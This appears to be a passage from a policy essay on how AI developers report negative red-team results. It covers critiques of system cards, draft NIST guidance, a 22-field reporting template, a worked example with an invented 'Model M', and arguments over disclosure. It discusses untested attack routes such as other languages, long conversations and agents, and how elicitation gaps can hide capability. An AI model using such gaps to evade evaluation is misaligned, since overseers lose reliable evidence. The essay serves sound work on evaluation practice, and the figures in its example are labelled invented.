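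All three analysts had helped write the checklist, and some of the scoring required judgement. They had also chosen reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so most other reports would probably have scored lower. The companies published all three reports before the checklist existed.

The missing items made the conclusions hard to assess. OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to, but below, its High threshold for biology. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, notes that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four tests OpenAI reported, and that OpenAI did not explain what result would have changed its conclusion. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that one biology benchmark was so easy that it could not rule out dangerous ability. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic used the benchmark again for Claude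 4 without mentioning this limitation.

Leaving out elicitation details could hide large differences between testers' results. On the same set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and METR got 0.51. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable, but a reader who had only the lower one could not tell how much of it was due to the model and how much to the testers.

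These reports are no longer current. Anthropic's 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 states which version the red teamers used, what score Anthropic counts as notable on the virology tasks, and how far the chemists on its panel disagreed. Each of these matches or nearly matches an item on the STREAM checklist. But this informal check of one card can't show whether developers in general have improved.

In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) examines several cards, including the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and argues that a score becomes consequential when the developer turns it into a claim about capability, remaining risk or release. A developer can report every score accurately and still make a claim that the scores don't support.

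### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives 31 March 2026 as the deadline for comments on the initial public draft. Under the draft, evaluators first define what they want to measure, then run the test, and finally analyse the results and report them with suitable qualifications.

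According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary, NIST stresses recording the settings used to run the model, such as how much it reasons before answering and how random its answers are. NIST also expects evaluators to set a budget. One example limits an agent to 500,000 tokens, weighted across what it reads and writes. Readers need to know the budget to interpret a negative result, because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through a task gets the same score as one that can't do the task.

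The draft is mainly about measuring capabilities, although NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to other properties. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton argued that accuracy alone is not enough and asked NIST to make reliability one of the main objectives of an evaluation. That change would matter for safety claims because two models with the same average score can differ in how often they behave unexpectedly.

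Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. A developer that runs the same 200 questions a thousand times will know the model's score on those questions almost exactly, but will still be unsure how the model would do on 200 new ones. NIST recommends statistical models that can estimate this uncertainty, and demonstrated them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A developer that publishes a margin of error should state which of the two accuracies it applies to.

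There is less official guidance on negative results from red teaming. The International Network excludes both red teaming and the interpretation of results from its July 2026 guide. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers studies of how much a model helps people, is a first draft open for comment until 22 February 2027. Canada's innovation department (ISED) says more broadly in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should share enough for readers to judge the quality and limits of the evaluation.

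### Kaur's template for a negative red-team result

Kaur offers a 22-field template for negative results. A developer would complete it for each model and each category of harm before citing the result in a safety case. Developers already have the data needed for only about a third of the fields, although Kaur claims they have it for all of them.

| What the developer needs | Fields |
|---|---|
| Its existing records | Category of harm and threat model; test procedure; what counts as one trial; number of trials; number of failures; answers sampled per prompt; upper bound |
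| A choice or an assumption | Correlation between similar prompts; effective sample size; upper bound adjusted for that correlation; smallest effect the test should detect; chance of detecting it; likelihood ratio required; strongest claim the test supports; whether the failure may be too rare for any affordable benchmark |
| New measurements | Detection rate on models known to be dangerous; alarm rate on acceptable models; evidence per trial and overall likelihood ratio, which depend on those two rates; distance between the test and real use; consistency across rewordings; success rate of kinds of attack kept out of development |

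Kaur acknowledges that the new measurements are difficult, partly because there is no large public collection of real attacks. A developer might have private records of attacks on its own products, but an outside evaluator usually wouldn't.

Kaur suggests estimating the correlation between results on similar prompts from the run itself, but if the model never failed, the run contains no information about whether failures cluster. The developer then has to take the figure from another run, such as the same prompts on an older model that sometimes failed, or assume the worst and count each family of similar prompts as a single trial.

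The template would also make some tests look larger than they are. Its formula for the effective sample size uses the number of answers sampled per prompt, whereas elsewhere in the preprint Kaur correctly uses the number of prompts in a family. With one answer per prompt, the template's formula makes no correction, even if the developer wrote 25 versions of each prompt. In the earlier example of 520 prompts in families of 25, it would give an effective sample size of 520 instead of 153.

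For the field on the strongest claim, Kaur lists claims in order of how many trials they require. Any number of clean trials supports an upper bound on the failure rate. If the failure rate of concern is 1 in 1,000, halving the odds of danger takes 1,386 clean trials, keeping the chance of false certification below 5% takes 2,995, and cutting the odds to a tenth takes 4,602. A developer with 2,100 clean trials can therefore claim only the upper bound and the halved odds.

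Developers have often left out even the simplest fields. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from 2023 to 2025 about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one rate of harm reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on one another.

A full statement needs information that Kaur's template and STREAM's checklist each leave out. Kaur's template has no fields for the safeguards that were on, the access evaluators had or the date the result expires. STREAM's checklist has no items for detection rates on control models or for cases that nobody tested.

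### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to publish the sentence "No harmful outputs were observed". The table turns it into a full statement. **Every name, number, date and refusal in it is invented.**

| Field | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | For English requests like those tested, the released system gives harmful help with biological weapons less than 6 times in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The test does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. |
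| System and version | Model M 3.2, as the public could use it on 4 May, with its refusals and biological filter on |
| Trials and upper bound | 3,000 requests, in 600 families of five rewordings, with one answer to each. The grader recorded no harmful answers. The upper bound is 0.6%. |
| Grading | An automated grader caught 180 of 200 harmful answers that the evaluators had planted. |
| Detection rate on controls | The test raised an alarm on all 10 control systems that fail about once in 100 requests, and on none of 10 acceptable systems. |
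| Cases covered | Direct requests and requests disguised as fiction or schoolwork, in single messages |
| Cases not covered | Other languages, longer conversations, uploaded files, agents with tools, and attackers who adapt to the system's replies |
| Access | Black-box. The evaluators asked for a version without refusals and for records of blocked requests. The developer refused the first for security reasons and gave no reason for refusing the second. |
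| Time allowed | 12 working days for testing, and two to interpret the results before release |
| What would overturn the claim | Monitoring that finds 6 or more harmful answers per 1,000 similar requests. The evaluators set this condition before testing. |
| Expiry | 4 November, or as soon as the developer trains the model further, changes the filter or adds a tool |

If the 3,000 requests were independent trials, the upper bound would be 0.1%. But the evaluators don't know how strongly the rewordings are correlated, so they count each family as one trial, which raises the bound to 0.5%. Allowing for harmful answers that the grader missed raises it to about 0.6%.

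The controls show how much a negative result should change a reader's mind. Ten detections out of ten support a detection rate of at least 74%, and no alarms on ten acceptable systems support an alarm rate of at most 26%, each at 95% confidence. At those limits, the likelihood ratio for a negative result is about 0.35, which would lower a reader's estimate that the system failed at least once in 100 requests from 20% to about 8%. The true change is probably larger, but ten controls of each kind are too few to establish that.

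Evaluators can fill in the access field with the levels that Charnock and colleagues devised to make such descriptions clearer. Here the level would be AL1, the lowest. They should still list what the developer refused, because two evaluations at the same level can have different gaps.

If nobody measured something, the table should list it as "not measured". A developer that has no controls can still publish the rest of the table, and the reader will know that the test's sensitivity is uncertain. Leaving the row out would let the reader assume that somebody had checked.

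Previous failures belong in the statement too. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports on frontier models published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company attributed to the finding. This is only weak evidence that the companies did nothing, because they may have fixed some of the faults without announcing it. But a reader who sees an adverse finding one year and a clean result the next can't tell whether the company fixed the fault or the second test missed it. One line on what the company changed, and whether anyone reran the original test, would help settle this.

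### Objections to disclosing this much

Detailed reports can help people misuse a model. An example question about a pathogen might contain useful information, and a full account of elicitation might show attackers how to get past refusals. A list of untested cases is also risky, since an attacker who reads that nobody tested the model in Zulu might try Zulu first.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave out sensitive details, show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. Under STREAM, a developer that does this still gets credit for the missing details. The third party should state what it read and whether any of it would weaken the published conclusion, because "we have seen the details" tells readers little.

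Most of the worked example could be published in full, because attackers gain almost nothing from knowing the number of trials, the time allowed or the expiry date. A developer could publish "several widely spoken languages not tested" and give the names only to the third party until those languages have been tested. Withholding the whole list of gaps would do more harm, because it would hide the limits of the result from everyone who relies on it, while attackers could still find the gaps by trial and error.

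Developers may also worry that published questions will end up in later models' training data. Reed and colleagues reply that one example is enough to show readers what a test is like, and that the developer can black out the dangerous parts. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

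Disclosure also takes time, and developers often finish their reports under pressure to release. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a standard list makes the work faster because staff no longer have to decide what to include. This is plausible for facts already in the developer's records, but less convincing for control models, which somebody has to build and test. A sensible compromise is to require controls only for results that a release decision depends on. If a model will have strong biological safeguards whatever the test result, the developer can skip the controls for that test and write "not measured".

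The objection that readers skip long caveats is harder to answer. A table of eleven rows at the back of a long system card will have little effect if the summary at the front still reads "no harmful outputs were observed". The summary therefore has to carry the most important limits itself. For the invented Model M, it could read:

> In 12 days of testing in English, outside evaluators got no harmful biological help from Model M 3.2 with its safeguards on. They estimated that the failure rate was below 6 in 1,000. They could not test the model without its safeguards, and did not test other languages, long conversations or agents.

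Fixed wording also helps busy readers. An auditor who qualifies an opinion has to put "Qualified Opinion" in the heading, so an investor can notice the problem without reading the rest. AI evaluators could use a similar heading whenever a developer refused access they needed. This would not prevent every misunderstanding. Decades of standard wording have not closed what auditors call the "expectation gap" between what an audit covers and what the public thinks it covers.

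### Who states the limits

The evaluators should write the statement of limits, because they know what they asked for and what they had to leave out. The developer has a reason to play down or omit the requests it refused. But many evaluators need the developer's consent to publish, which lets the developer block the list of those refusals.

The developer and the evaluators can agree in the contract, before anyone knows the results, on what may be removed and what may be published. The developer could keep the right to remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers. The evaluators would keep the right to publish the scope of their work, the access they had, the time they spent and the fact that the developer removed something. None of these reveals how to misuse a model. METR and Redwood Research had no right to disclose redactions on their own in the summer 2026 pilot at OpenAI,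 so readers of the public summary had to rely on OpenAI to tell them whether anything had been removed.

If the contract doesn't give evaluators these rights, the developer has to state the limits in its system card, including its power to block publication. It should also give the evaluators' full report to someone who can object without its permission, such as a government institute. A board committee is better than nobody, but it is a weaker choice because it is part of the developer.

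Some agreements might forbid evaluators to reveal even that they took part. In that case, their silence is not evidence about the model. Evaluators can refuse such terms. If they accept, the developer should not cite their work as outside testing.
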